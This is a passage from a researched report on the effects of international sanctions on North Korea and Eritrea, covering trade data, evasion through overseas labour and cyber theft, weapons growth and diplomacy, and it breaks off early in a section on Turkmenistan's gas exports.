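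|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.82 | 6.5 | +3.9 |
| 2017 | 1.77 | 5.6 | −3.5 |
| 2018 | 0.24 | 2.8 | −4.1 |
| 2019 | 0.28 | 3.2 | +0.4 |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −4.5 |
| 2021 | 0.08 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 2022 | 0.16 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 2023 | 0.33 | 2.8 | +3.1 |
| 2024 | 0.36 | 2.7 | +3.7 |
| 2025 | 0.47 | 3.1 | +3.5 |

Exports fell by more than 90 percent in two years. Few countries have lost so much legal income so quickly, and China, which bought almost everything North Korea sold, must have done much of the enforcing. The remaining exports were a mix of goods that the Council had not banned. CNA's *North Korea growth topped 3% for third straight year in 2025* (2026) lists feathers, wigs, toys and sporting goods among the leading exports.

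Output fell much less than trade did. It dropped about 7 percent over 2017 and 2018, and poor harvests caused some of that. Peksen cites research suggesting that countries under sanctions lose about 3 percent of national output on average, so North Korea's loss was larger than average, but it was less than a quarter of the country's loss in the 1990s. The next large fall in output came in 2020, after the government closed the border to keep out COVID-19. The closure cut North Koreans off from foreign goods more thoroughly than Security Council sanctions ever had, and total trade in 2021 was less than a quarter of its 2019 level.

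Growth then returned, and output has passed its 2017 level, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). But 2017 was itself a year of sanctions and recession, and multiplying out the yearly growth rates leaves the economy in 2025 about 2 percent smaller than in 2016. If it had kept growing at 1 percent a year, roughly its pace before the sanctions, it would be about 12 percent larger than it is. That gap is a rough estimate of the combined cost of sanctions and the border closure, and there is no good way to separate the two.

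The Bank of Korea's estimates of the North's economy are shaky because Pyongyang publishes no official statistics, so the bank works from intelligence and trade data. The estimates may overstate the damage from sanctions when smuggling replaces some of the lost legal trade. It is also hard to judge hunger from a growth rate, because an economy can grow by making shells for Russia while ordinary people eat no better.

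### How North Korea replaced the money

Imports fell much less than exports. In 2025 North Korea imported $2.66 billion of goods and exported $470 million, according to Lebanon24's *North Korea's Economy Grows for a Third Year*, an Arabic-language article based on Reuters reporting. The trade deficit was about $2.2 billion, up from about $0.9 billion in 2016. Hardly anyone lends to North Korea, so aid or money that customs records don't capture must be covering most of the deficit.

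North Korea gets part of its fuel through smuggling at sea. In a typical ship-to-ship transfer, a tanker leaves port with papers for another destination and switches off the transponder that broadcasts its position. It then meets a North Korean vessel on the open sea, and the crews pump the fuel across. Coal goes the other way, often with papers that give a false origin. Before Russia shut down the UN's Panel of Experts, the panel repeatedly estimated that fuel deliveries were well above the legal cap. China and Russia disputed how it made those estimates.

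Overseas labor is a steadier source of income. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) is the fullest account, published by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven governments set up to do the panel's work. The report estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad in at least 17 countries, and earned the state between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Under the 2017 resolutions, they should all have gone home by the end of 2019.

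| Where | Workers | How the arrangement works |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20,000 to 70,000 | About 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, after 10,000 to 20,000 had gone home |
| Russia | 15,000 to 30,000 | Some enter on student visas; some build military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan |

The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of the workers' wages. Some end up in debt because the state demands more than they earn. Labor income also depends less on one industry than coal income did, since a worker can move from a seafood plant to a building site or a software job if one employer drops out.

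The MSMT's ranges are wide and hard to reconcile. Dividing the lowest earnings by the lowest number of workers gives about $12,600 each, but the average worker in Russia earns only about $7,500 a year and workers in China often earn less. Highly paid computer specialists may explain some of the gap, since the MSMT says they can earn up to $10,000 a month. The governments behind the estimates used their own information and open sources, and say they could not independently verify every media report they used. They warned 35 countries before publication and included substantive replies. It is fairly safe to conclude that tens of thousands of North Koreans still work abroad illegally, but any single figure for their earnings is much less certain.

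Computer crime has probably earned North Korea more than either coal or labor in recent years. The UN panel investigated dozens of suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, with losses of about $3 billion. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Bans on coal or textiles do nothing to stop this kind of theft because it needs no port, cargo or trading partner. The thieves do lose some of the value to brokers, frozen accounts and price changes when they turn the coins into money they can spend.

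The Bybit theft and the estimated earnings from workers abroad add up to between $1.95 billion and $2.3 billion, close to the gap in recorded trade. The comparison is rough because a theft of that size does not happen every year, the thieves probably kept much less than they stole, and North Korea had workers abroad before 2017, so their wages are not all new income. Even so, the sums are large enough to explain how North Korea can keep importing on this scale while selling goods such as wigs and toys.

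Since 2023 Russia has given North Korea another source of income. North Korea has supplied shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine. It has also sent about 14,000 to 15,000 troops, according to Ukrainian and South Korean estimates in The Straits Times' *Trump says he might meet with North Korea's Kim Jong Un*. A Bank of Korea official told AFP that foreign currency earned from the deployment had lifted national income, which rose 9.4 percent in 2025 before adjustment for inflation. CNA cites a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate that more than 7,000 North Korean soldiers were killed or wounded in the Kursk region.

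Sanctions still matter when North Korea evades them, because evasion costs money. The country has to pay for false papers and for the risk smugglers take, and buyers of its illegal coal can demand a discount because it has few other customers. Sanctions therefore work partly as a tax on North Korea's trade, though most of the tax goes to middlemen.

### How enforcement broke down

Security Council sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, so any permanent member can veto an attempt to lift them. But the Council had to renew the mandate of its Panel of Experts every year. The panel was a small group of specialists who tracked ships, companies and bank accounts and published what they found. It had been looking into evidence that Russia was buying North Korean weapons when Russia vetoed the renewal on March 28, 2024. China abstained, the other 13 members voted in favor, and the panel closed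 at the end of April. In May 2022, Russia and China had vetoed a resolution that would have tightened the sanctions.

Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands then set up the MSMT with the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. It can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and every member besides the United States is an American ally or close partner. The old panel included Chinese and Russian experts. Their presence slowed its work and led to arguments over wording, but Beijing and Moscow found it harder to dismiss findings that those experts had accepted.

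North Korea's sanctioned coal trade may have rebounded since 2019. According to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026), the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group in Seoul, and the British research group Data Desk counted 783 large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports in 2019 and 3,756 in 2025. Sanctioned ships also made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019. The researchers found that companies tied to the defense ministry run almost all of the coal trade and pass the earnings to the military and security agencies. Political prisoners and unpaid soldiers do some of the mining.

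The evidence supports a rebound in shipping better than a rebound in coal income. The count includes all large cargo ships, whatever they carry, and it could also rise because satellites photographed the ports more often. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025. The Citizens' Alliance calls this a bare minimum, since it would fill fewer than 40 large bulk carriers. But that tonnage is about 7 percent of what China bought in 2016, and would be worth about $80 million at 2016 prices. Even if the true figure is several times higher, coal exports remain far below their 2016 level. Lebanon24 reports that the Bank of Korea thinks coal production fell in 2025. The border closure of 2020 to 2022 falls between the two years being compared, so some of the rise in shipping is the normal recovery of trade after the pandemic.

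The sanctions remained in force after the veto. The Security Council's sanctions committee for North Korea still maintains its list and amended one entry on November 13, 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But the UN has no body to find new violators, and the Council does not agree on punishing them.

Western governments have tried to fill the gap with their own sanctions lists. On October 12, 2026, the European Union added three people and four organizations, accusing them of breaking UN sanctions or supporting the weapons programs. Ten European countries outside the EU, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, adopted the same measures (The Brussels Times, *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea*, 2026). The additions were a small part of a package of 1,569 names, most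 of them in Russia's arms industry (Reddy, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*, 2026). Later that month the United States sanctioned two Russians and several people who appeared to be North Korean (Irish Examiner, *US issues new North Korea-related sanctions*, 2026). In the same period it also took measures against North Koreans who take remote computer jobs under false identities (Steptoe, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2026).

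Listings like these can close a bank account or scare off a supplier who does business in Europe or America, but they matter much less to a Russian arms factory already under sanctions, and they do not bind Chinese employers. Peksen similarly argues in *Authoritarian Regimes and Economic Sanction Effectiveness* (2016) that the countries most willing to sanction North Korea have little trade left with it to cut.

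On September 21, 2026, North Korea's foreign ministry accused the MSMT of fabricating the labor report and described the country's dealings with others as normal economic cooperation. It said no new sanctions would block the country's development, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026). In November, Kim Jong Un's sister condemned Switzerland for sanctioning a children's camp that had hosted Ukrainian children from areas under Russian occupation. She said the sanctions had left an "indelible stain", as Lidovky.cz's *Diplomatická válka?* (2026) reported in Czech. Switzerland had reopened its diplomatic office in Pyongyang only the month before. These statements are weak evidence of how much the sanctions hurt, because the government would make them either way.

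### Did sanctions slow the weapons program?

If the aim was to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, sanctions have failed. The country had tested one nuclear device when the Security Council first sanctioned it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) now estimates that it has about 60 warheads, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for at least 30 more, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. SIPRI's estimate for 2023 was 30, according to Dong-Ilbo's *SIPRI Estimates North Korea Has 60 Nuclear Warheads* (2026, in Korean). North Korea has also tested solid-fuel missiles that may be able to reach the United States. These are easier to hide and quicker to launch because crews do not have to fuel them first.

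These figures are estimates, because outsiders cannot count North Korea's warheads. SIPRI works mainly from how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country may have made, then judges how much has gone into weapons. VOA's *SIPRI Raises Its Estimate of North Korean Warheads from 50 to 60* (2026), in Korean, notes that SIPRI describes its figures as highly uncertain and believes all 60 warheads are in storage, not mounted on missiles. The arsenal's growth is clearer than its exact size. In late November 2026 Kim toured plants that make nuclear material, and state media published photographs of what appeared to be rows of centrifuges.

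Without sanctions, North Korea's arsenal might have been larger or come sooner. Peksen considers the sanctions a failure overall, but thinks that bans on selling the country dual-use technology (goods with both civilian and military uses) could delay more advanced weapons. This is plausible, because a missile engineer who cannot order a part openly has to find a smuggler, pay more and wait longer, and may receive something that does not work. Interceptions at sea and in foreign ports have also deprived the program of equipment and income.

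It is very hard to show how large the delay was, because nobody can observe a North Korea that was free to trade, and the country's fastest gains came when sanctions were tightest. It carried out three of its six nuclear tests and its first intercontinental launches in 2016 and 2017. On SIPRI's figures, the arsenal then doubled between 2023 and 2026, growing by about ten warheads a year, while recorded exports were still far below their 2016 level. Sanctions may still have had an effect, since the decisions behind the growth may go back years, but the growth suggests that money was not the main constraint. North Korea mines its own uranium and can build its own centrifuges, so a ban on imports can block less of what it needs than in the 1990s.

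Kim's demands are the stronger evidence that the later sanctions hurt. When he met Donald Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon. In return, his foreign minister said, he wanted the UN Security Council to lift the parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that affected the civilian economy. He would hardly have offered his main concession for relief from sanctions that did not matter to him. American officials replied that this would remove nearly all the pressure while leaving him his warheads and his other facilities, and the summit ended without a deal.

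### What negotiations achieved

The longest halt in North Korea's nuclear program began in 1994, 12 years before the first UN sanctions. North Korea was preparing to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear site and asked the Security Council for sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and by October the two governments had signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under international inspection and stopped building two larger reactors. The United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two modern reactors that would be harder to use for making bombs.

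The freeze lasted about eight years. North Korea never finished the two reactors it had been building, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the oil deliveries stopped. Pyongyang expelled the inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Critics see the secret enrichment as proof that North Korea never intended to comply, while defenders point out that the promised reactors were years behind schedule. Both points are consistent with the deal having limited plutonium while it lasted but left another route to the bomb open.

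Financial pressure and relief can work together, as they did in a smaller episode. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and other banks became nervous about North Korean customers. Pyongyang refused to shut its Yongbyon reactor until the money was returned. It got the money back and then shut the reactor in July 2007, but resumed work there in 2009. Peksen writes that the financial measures had a short-lived effect because North Korean traders found other channels.

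The talks of 2018 and 2019 achieved less. In April 2018 Kim announced a halt to nuclear and intercontinental missile tests, and in May he had the tunnels at his test site blown up in front of foreign journalists. At their first summit, in Singapore in June, he and Trump promised new relations between their countries, a lasting peace on the Korean Peninsula, work toward its "complete denuclearization" and the return of the remains of American soldiers. Knewz's *Kim Jong Un twists the knife on Trump after leaving him hanging* (2026) lists these four points, none of which limited warheads or the production of nuclear material. Kim resumed intercontinental launches in March 2022.

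Whether sanctions brought Kim to those talks is disputed. The timing fits, since North Korea's exports had just collapsed. But Kim had also declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017, so he may have felt secure enough to negotiate and wanted the prestige of meeting an American president. Sanctions probably explain his demands in Hanoi better than his decision to negotiate.

Kim Jong Un now has less reason to ask for sanctions relief. Trump has tried several times since 2025 to reopen contact, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Hindustan Times' *Trump's renewed outreach to Kim Jong Un stalls*. American officials reportedly discussed a formal end to the Korean War, liaison offices and wording that did not demand immediate disarmament, in return for limits on tests. North Korea's UN mission sent back a letter from Trump unopened, according to Jang's account of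 the same report in *Trump denies Kim snub as he signals openess to talks*. Trump denies that Kim snubbed him, and an administration official denied any effort to arrange a meeting, but Trump confirmed that the two had not been in contact recently.

The proposals would be a large change in American policy, which has called for complete disarmament for decades. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser who negotiated with North Korea, told the Wall Street Journal that many experts now think talks may have to aim for arms control instead. Croucher (2026), in *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man*, argues for the same change because demanding complete disarmament has not stopped Kim from building about 60 bombs. But a cap on warheads needs inspectors, and North Korea has not allowed any in since 2009. Sanctions relief is also worth less to Kim than it was at the Hanoi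 summit, now that Russia pays for his shells and soldiers and China still employs his workers.

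## What did sanctions, and then their removal, do in Eritrea?

Foreign governments have twice imposed sanctions on Eritrea and later removed them, so the country can be compared during and after sanctions. The United Nations imposed an arms embargo in 2009 and ended it in 2018. The United States sanctioned the ruling party and the army in 2021 and dropped those sanctions in September 2026. Both campaigns were meant to limit the harm Isaias did to neighboring countries, not to change how he governs Eritreans. The Security Council wanted him to stop backing armed groups in Somalia and to leave land that Djibouti claimed, and Washington wanted his troops out of Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia.

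### The UN embargo of 2009

After their border war of 1998 to 2000, Eritrea and Ethiopia supported each other's enemies. Ethiopian troops entered Somalia in 2006 to defend its weak transitional government, and Eritrea helped the Islamist groups fighting them. In June 2008 Eritrean soldiers also clashed with Djibouti's at Ras Doumeira, a headland on the Red Sea that both countries claim. The African Union asked the Security Council to act, and on December 23, 2009 the Council voted 13 to 1 to impose sanctions on Eritrea, with Libya against and China abstaining.

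In 2009 the UN Security Council demanded that Eritrea stop arming groups such as al-Shabaab, the main Islamist force in Somalia, withdraw from the disputed headland and account for Djiboutian soldiers missing since the clash. It banned arms sales to and from Eritrea and authorized a committee to freeze the assets and restrict the travel of people it named, who could include Eritrea's political and military leaders (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Eritrea over Its Role in Somalia*, 2009). Eritrea's ambassador called the resolution shameful and "based on fabricated lies", according to Malaysiakini's *UN slaps sanctions on Eritrea*.

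The committee never named an Eritrean official or company under these powers, so in practice the UN sanctions were an arms embargo and a public rebuke.

### What the UN monitors found

A UN Monitoring Group of arms and finance specialists tracked whether Eritrea complied with the sanctions. In its most damaging report, in 2011, the group described payments from Eritrea's embassy in Nairobi to people linked to al-Shabaab and accused Eritrean intelligence of plotting to bomb an African Union summit in Addis Ababa that January. From 2012 on, it found no evidence that Eritrea was still supporting al-Shabaab, and credited this partly to foreign pressure. But it kept finding that Eritrea was helping armed groups fighting the Ethiopian government.

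The dispute with Djibouti also eased. In June 2010, six months after the vote, Eritrea withdrew its troops under an agreement Qatar had brokered, and Qatari soldiers took up positions between the two armies. Eritrea released four Djiboutian prisoners in 2016, though Djibouti said others were still missing.

Isaias therefore seems to have given way on much of what the Council asked. This fits von Soest's view that authoritarian rulers will accept limited demands that don't threaten their power. But Isaias may have been losing interest in Somalia anyway. Ethiopia had withdrawn its troops in January 2009, eleven months before the vote, so he gained less by paying Ethiopia's opponents there. The monitors' later findings are also weaker than they look, because Eritrea stopped letting them into the country after 2011.

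### Why the Council lifted the sanctions

By 2012 the monitors had stopped finding evidence that Eritrea supported al-Shabaab, but the sanctions lasted another six years. Ethiopia and the United States opposed lifting them, and Eritrea's continued backing of Ethiopian rebels gave the two countries grounds to object.

The deadlock ended because Ethiopia's government changed. Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in April 2018 and agreed to accept a 2002 border ruling that his predecessors had resisted. He and Isaias signed a peace declaration in July, and Abiy asked the UN to end the sanctions. The Council lifted them unanimously on November 14, noting that the monitors had found no conclusive evidence of support for al-Shabaab during their current mandate or the four before it.

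The Council could have cited most of that evidence years earlier. In 2009 it had promised to review the measures in light of Eritrea's compliance, but a rival's consent mattered more. A ruler who meets a demand and gets nothing for six years has little reason to meet the next one, which weakens sanctions as an incentive.

For years Isaias had justified open-ended national service by pointing to the unresolved border, but it stayed in place after the 2018 settlement. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, a New York organization that works to prevent mass atrocities, notes in *Eritrea* (2026) that the settlement brought no significant improvement in human rights. The European Union nevertheless began paying for machinery for an Eritrean road project that used conscript labor, and ended its support only after war broke out in Tigray.

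### How the state pays its way

Eritrea gets little foreign aid. Isaias closed the American aid agency's mission in 2005 and has turned down or restricted other donors. The government publishes no budget, so every figure for its income is an outside estimate. Its main sources of income are conscript labor, mining, a tax on Eritreans abroad, and the money they send home.

A 1995 law set the term of national service at 18 months for men and women aged 18 to 40, but since 2002 the government has kept many people in service for years or decades. Conscripts serve in the army, build roads and dams, farm, teach and staff government offices. For a long time the usual pay was about 500 nakfa a month, or $33 at the official exchange rate, though it has since risen for some conscripts.

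Nobody outside the government knows how many people serve or what their work is worth. Suppose the number is 200,000 and the state pays each $1,000 a year less than a free worker would accept. It would then save $200 million a year, about a tenth of the economy, which the International Monetary Fund last estimated at roughly $2 billion, for 2019. The true figure could be well above or below that. Forced labor is also often unproductive, and Geopolitical Monitor describes the military's businesses as extremely inefficient.

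Bisha, Eritrea's first large modern mine, began producing gold in early 2011, just over a year after the UN voted to impose sanctions. The Canadian company Nevsun owned 60 percent and the state 40 percent. In its first year the mine sold about 380,000 ounces, worth around $600 million at that year's prices, when Eritrea's annual economic output was about $2 billion. The state received only part of that revenue, through its share of the profits, taxes and royalties. Even so, its export income rose sharply while it was under sanctions.

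A Chinese company, Zijin, bought Nevsun in 2018, and the Bisha mine now mainly produces copper and zinc. Mining also relied on national service. Former conscripts sued Nevsun in Canada, alleging that a contractor had forced them to work at Bisha. In February 2020, Canada's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, and Nevsun settled later that year for an undisclosed sum.

Eritrea has taxed its citizens abroad at 2 percent of their income since the 1990s. Consulates enforce the tax by refusing services to people who have not paid. An Eritrean in Stockholm may need proof of payment to renew a passport, get a birth certificate or settle an inheritance at home. People who fled national service often must also sign a statement of regret and accept punishment for leaving. Some people pay because they fear for relatives in Eritrea.

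Geopolitical Monitor puts the diaspora at a conservative 700,000 to one million people. Many earn very little. According to guidance reproduced in *UNHCR on Eritrea* (Plaut, 2026), the UN refugee agency knew of more than 679,000 Eritrean refugees and asylum seekers by December 2025, and the main host countries included Ethiopia, Sudan, Uganda and Egypt. If 200,000 people abroad earned an average of $30,000 and all paid the 2% tax, it would raise $120 million a year. If one in four paid, it would raise $30 million. A widely repeated figure for 2010 to 2013 is about $73 million, or roughly $18 million a year. The lower figures are more plausible, since many exiles refuse to pay.

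Several governments have tried to stop the collection:

- In December 2011 the Security Council condemned Eritrea's use of the tax to destabilize the region and told states to act against officials who collected it through threats or fraud.
- Britain told the Eritrean embassy in 2011 to stop collecting the tax until it could show that its methods were lawful.
- Canada expelled Eritrea's consul in Toronto in 2013 after he continued to collect it.
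- The Netherlands expelled the embassy's top diplomat in 2018.
- In 2022 Germany's highest administrative court ruled that the authorities could not require an Eritrean refugee to sign the statement of regret to get a passport.

These efforts have probably reduced collection of the tax without ending it. Taxing citizens abroad is legal, and the United States does it too, so a host government has to prove coercion, and witnesses are often afraid to speak. Embassies can also tell people to pay through relatives in Asmara, where no foreign police force can intervene. The German ruling may work better because an Eritrean who can get a German travel document doesn't need to go to the consulate, and so has one less reason to pay.

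The money that Eritreans abroad send to their families is probably worth far more than the tax, though there are no reliable recent figures. Some estimates from the 2000s put it at about a third of national output. The state profits from this money by controlling currency exchange. If the official rate is 15 nakfa to the dollar and the street rate is 45, a family that receives $100 through official channels gets 1,500 nakfa instead of 4,500, and the government keeps the dollars. Whenever the gap between the rates was wide, families had a reason to use informal channels. The gap narrowed after the government replaced the currency in 2015 and limited cash withdrawals.

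Emigration deprives the government of workers but brings in foreign currency. People flee national service, find work abroad, and support relatives whom the state would otherwise have to feed.

### The war in Tigray and the American sanctions

In November 2020 war broke out between Ethiopia's government and the regional authorities in Tigray. Eritrean troops crossed the border to fight on the Ethiopian government's side. Human rights investigators accused them of killing hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum that month, and later of widespread rape and looting. Eritrea's government denied for months that its troops were there. In March 2021 Abiy announced that Eritrea had agreed to withdraw them, but many stayed.

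The United States began by sanctioning one man, General Filipos Woldeyohannes, the army's chief of staff, in August 2021 under a separate human rights program. In September President Joe Biden declared a national emergency over northern Ethiopia, which gave the Treasury power to impose wider sanctions. On November 12 the Treasury sanctioned the Eritrean Defense Forces, the ruling party, the party's holding company Hidri Trust, its Red Sea Trading Corporation and two senior officials. The program created under the emergency had no other targets as of May 2026, when the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counted four entities and two individuals under it.

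The sanctions froze any property these targets had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them. Most international payments in dollars pass through American banks, so a supplier in Dubai or Nairobi could also have trouble paying the party's companies or getting paid by them. But these sanctions did not automatically cover firms that a listed body mostly owned, as American sanctions usually do. The Treasury did not list the state's mining company, and buyers of Eritrean copper and zinc could keep buying as before.

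The sanctions did not keep Eritrean troops out of the war. When fighting resumed in August 2022, Eritrea called up reservists and joined a large offensive, and its forces helped capture the city of Shire in October. Ethiopia and the Tigrayans ended the war with a peace agreement in November 2022, but Eritrea was not a party to it. Eritrean troops left the main towns over the next few months, but the Global Centre reports that they have remained in border areas and committed further killings and sexual violence there.

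Eritrea might have sent even more troops without the sanctions, but there is little sign of it. Isaias regarded Tigray's leaders, who had dominated Ethiopia's government during the border war, as his most dangerous enemies. He had a chance to destroy their army with Ethiopia's help, and that mattered more to him than access to American banks.

### Washington lets the sanctions lapse

Under American law, a national emergency of this kind ends after a year unless the president renews it. Donald Trump renewed this one on September 8, 2025 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Ethiopia*, 2025), but let it expire on September 17, 2026. The next day the Treasury removed the party, the army, the two companies and the officials from its sanctions list. It did not have to find that Eritrea had changed its behavior. Other American restrictions may still apply, according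 to Azernews' *US removes sanctions on Eritrean military and ruling party*.

The State Department said Trump had acted "to advance US regional interests". The New Indian Express' *US lifts sanctions on Eritrea, with eye on Red Sea* (AFP, 2026) reports that officials called implementation of the 2022 peace deal "uneven" but thought it was time to adapt to current realities. Iran's conflict with the United States had blocked the Strait of Hormuz, making the Red Sea a more important route for oil. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had also been advancing near the Bab el-Mandeb Strait at the sea's southern end, across from Eritrea.

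September 18, 2026, was the 25th anniversary of the arrests of leading politicians and journalists who had criticized Isaias, according to *Eritrea: what hope of justice for "Africa's North Korea"?* (2026), published by JusticeInfo, a news site that covers war crimes and justice. Nobody has heard from them since.

### Did the sanctions do great damage?

Eritrea's information minister, Yemane Gebremeskel, called the sanctions unwarranted and said they had caused considerable damage, according to *US lifts sanctions targeting Eritrea's ruling party and the military* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In an interview published by Arab News, he said they had done "significant economic damage" and discouraged investment.

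Yemane gave no figures, and the government does not publish the accounts needed to check his claim. The sanctions probably did some harm. Foreign banks and investors might have avoided the whole country instead of working out which of its companies were on the list, and the listed trading company would have had more trouble importing goods. But the sanctions did not cover the main exports, China was already the chief buyer, and the economy was poor and under tight state control well before 2021. Yemane also had reason to exaggerate, since blaming foreigners for poverty draws attention away from national service and the government's other policies.

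One test of his claim is whether investment and trade pick up noticeably now that the sanctions are gone, as they should if the sanctions were a major obstacle. A few months is too short a time for any gain to show, and a new war with Ethiopia could hide one.

### National service and human rights since then

The most detailed recent account is *Situation of human rights in Eritrea* (2026) by Mohamed Abdelsalam Babiker, the UN Human Rights Council's independent expert on Eritrea. Babiker found no reform of national service between April 2025 and April 2026. He received reports of mass round-ups in July, August and December 2025, as tension with Ethiopia grew. Security forces searched houses and sealed the homes of people in hiding, and some young men gave themselves up to get detained relatives released. The army also recalled people it had already discharged.

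Eritrea has never let Babiker into the country, so he relies on interviews with refugees, victims' families and other witnesses, along with documents and photographs. People who have fled may not be typical of those who stay, but his findings agree with those of other organizations. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Eritrea 2025* also describes indefinite conscription, which it says sometimes amounts to slavery. Students still spend their last year of school at Sawa, a military camp. Isaias attended their graduation on July 11, 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *A New Generation of Eritreans Enters Indefinite Service* (2026). An American envoy met his foreign minister the same month.

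Eritrea made one small improvement in late 2025, when the government released 13 people it had held for many years. *Extend the Special Rapporteur's Mandate* (2026), a joint letter from human rights groups, cited no broader improvement and estimated that Eritrea was still arbitrarily detaining more than 10,000 people. The releases came while American sanctions were in force, but nobody has shown that the sanctions caused them.

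Babiker's report ends before Washington lifted its sanctions. The Global Centre's assessment of November 16, 2026 covers the two months afterward and finds that renewed foreign engagement had brought no significant political or human rights reform. Two months is a short period, but the eight years since the UN lifted its sanctions suggest the same conclusion.

Large-scale fighting resumed in northern Ethiopia in late September, days after the sanctions were lifted. Ethiopia accused Eritrea of backing the Tigrayan-led opposition, its enemy in the last war, and Eritrea denied it. The timing suggests that lifting the sanctions may have made Isaias more willing to fight, but both countries had been moving troops toward the border since mid-2025, when the sanctions were still in place. The stronger criticism is that Washington gave up a form of pressure just when it might have needed it.

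### Did Washington trade pressure for access to the coast?

Many observers connect the decision to lift sanctions with Eritrea's more than 1,000 kilometers of Red Sea coast, and the timing supports them. When Trump renewed the emergency in September 2025, the Tigray war had been over for almost three years, so its end cannot explain why he dropped the sanctions a year later. Northern Ethiopia was no calmer in 2026, but the danger to shipping had changed. allAfrica's French-language analysis *Érythrée* argues that Washington probably saw lifting the sanctions as the most logical way to strengthen its position after the Houthis took the opposite shore of the strait.

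Trump's adviser Massad Boulos met Eritrean officials in Cairo in July 2026 to discuss regional security as attacks on Red Sea shipping increased, according to *Washington Deepens Engagement With Somalia, Eritrea* (2026). Eritrea's Ministry of Information reported in *Senior Eritrean delegation meets with United States (US) officials* that, after the delisting, a senior Eritrean delegation met American officials and the two sides agreed to discuss trade, investment and regional peace in more detail.

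The evidence that Eritrea gave something in return is much weaker. Boulos denied any secret deal, according to The National's *US envoy rejects claims of 'secret' Eritrea deal* (2026), though an envoy would probably deny one even if it existed. Yemane described the earlier meetings as initial discussions. Neither government has announced a base or port rights, and Eritrea's foreign minister has said that the countries along the Red Sea should decide how to manage navigation there.

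Washington may also have been ready to let the emergency lapse because it was already winding down measures left over from the Tigray war, having lifted its arms embargo on Ethiopia in May 2026. The State Department itself, though, cites the wider region as its reason.

In an earlier case of foreign access, the United Arab Emirates began building a base in 2015 at Assab, a port in southern Eritrea, for its war in Yemen. UN monitors warned that this could breach the arms embargo, and the base soon appeared in satellite photographs, but the Security Council did nothing about it. The Emirates used the base until they dismantled much of it in 2021. The arrangement gave them access to the coast and gave Isaias a wealthy partner while UN sanctions were still in place.

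Satellite images could also settle whether the United States has a military base in Eritrea, since a working base is hard to hide. For now, the evidence suggests that Washington dropped its sanctions in the hope of better relations with a country on an important coast, without a public commitment from Eritrea in return. On December 2, 2026, Eritrea's foreign ministry called its ports "the sole and exclusive prerogative of the Eritrean people", according to Mereja's *Eritrea foreign ministry says ports are Eritreans' "sole and exclusive prerogative"*. The statement was aimed at Ethiopia, which wants its own access to the sea, but it would also make it awkward for Eritrea to defend an agreement giving the United States control of a port.

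## Can foreign buyers change how Turkmenistan is ruled?

The United Nations has never sanctioned Turkmenistan, and the main trade measure against it is an American ban on its cotton. Yet its government may depend on foreigners more directly than Kim Jong Un's or Isaias's does, because it gets most of its income from natural gas and nearly all its gas exports go to China. Escribà-Folch and Wright would expect a personalist ruler in that position to be easy to hurt. Foreign buyers have hurt Turkmenistan several times since 2009, but always in disputes about prices, volumes or debts. Those disputes show how the regime copes with lost income, but not how it responds to a demand for reform. The much smaller cotton trade is a better test of that, because foreign governments and clothing brands have asked for one specific change there.

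### The gas trade since 2009

Turkmenistan has the world's fourth-largest proven gas reserves but no access to the open sea, so it sells its gas by pipeline. A pipeline takes years to build and reaches only a few possible customers. The Soviet-era lines ran north, and for a time Russia bought up to 40 billion cubic meters (bcm) a year, according to an interview with Gurbanguly Berdymukhamedov reported by the Russian news agency Prime. Iran bought smaller amounts.

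Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, had agreed to pay Turkmenistan close to European prices just before the financial crisis cut demand in Europe. In April 2009 it suddenly took much less gas, and a pipeline near the Uzbek border exploded. Turkmenistan blamed Gazprom for cutting the flow without proper warning. Sales to Russia stopped until January 2010, then resumed at about a quarter of the old level.

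China limited the damage by lending Turkmenistan $4 billion in 2009 to develop its largest gas field and by importing gas through a new pipeline across Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, which opened that December. The official exchange rate stayed at 2.85 manats to the dollar, and households kept receiving free gas, water and electricity. Outsiders saw little sign of a crisis in ordinary people's lives.

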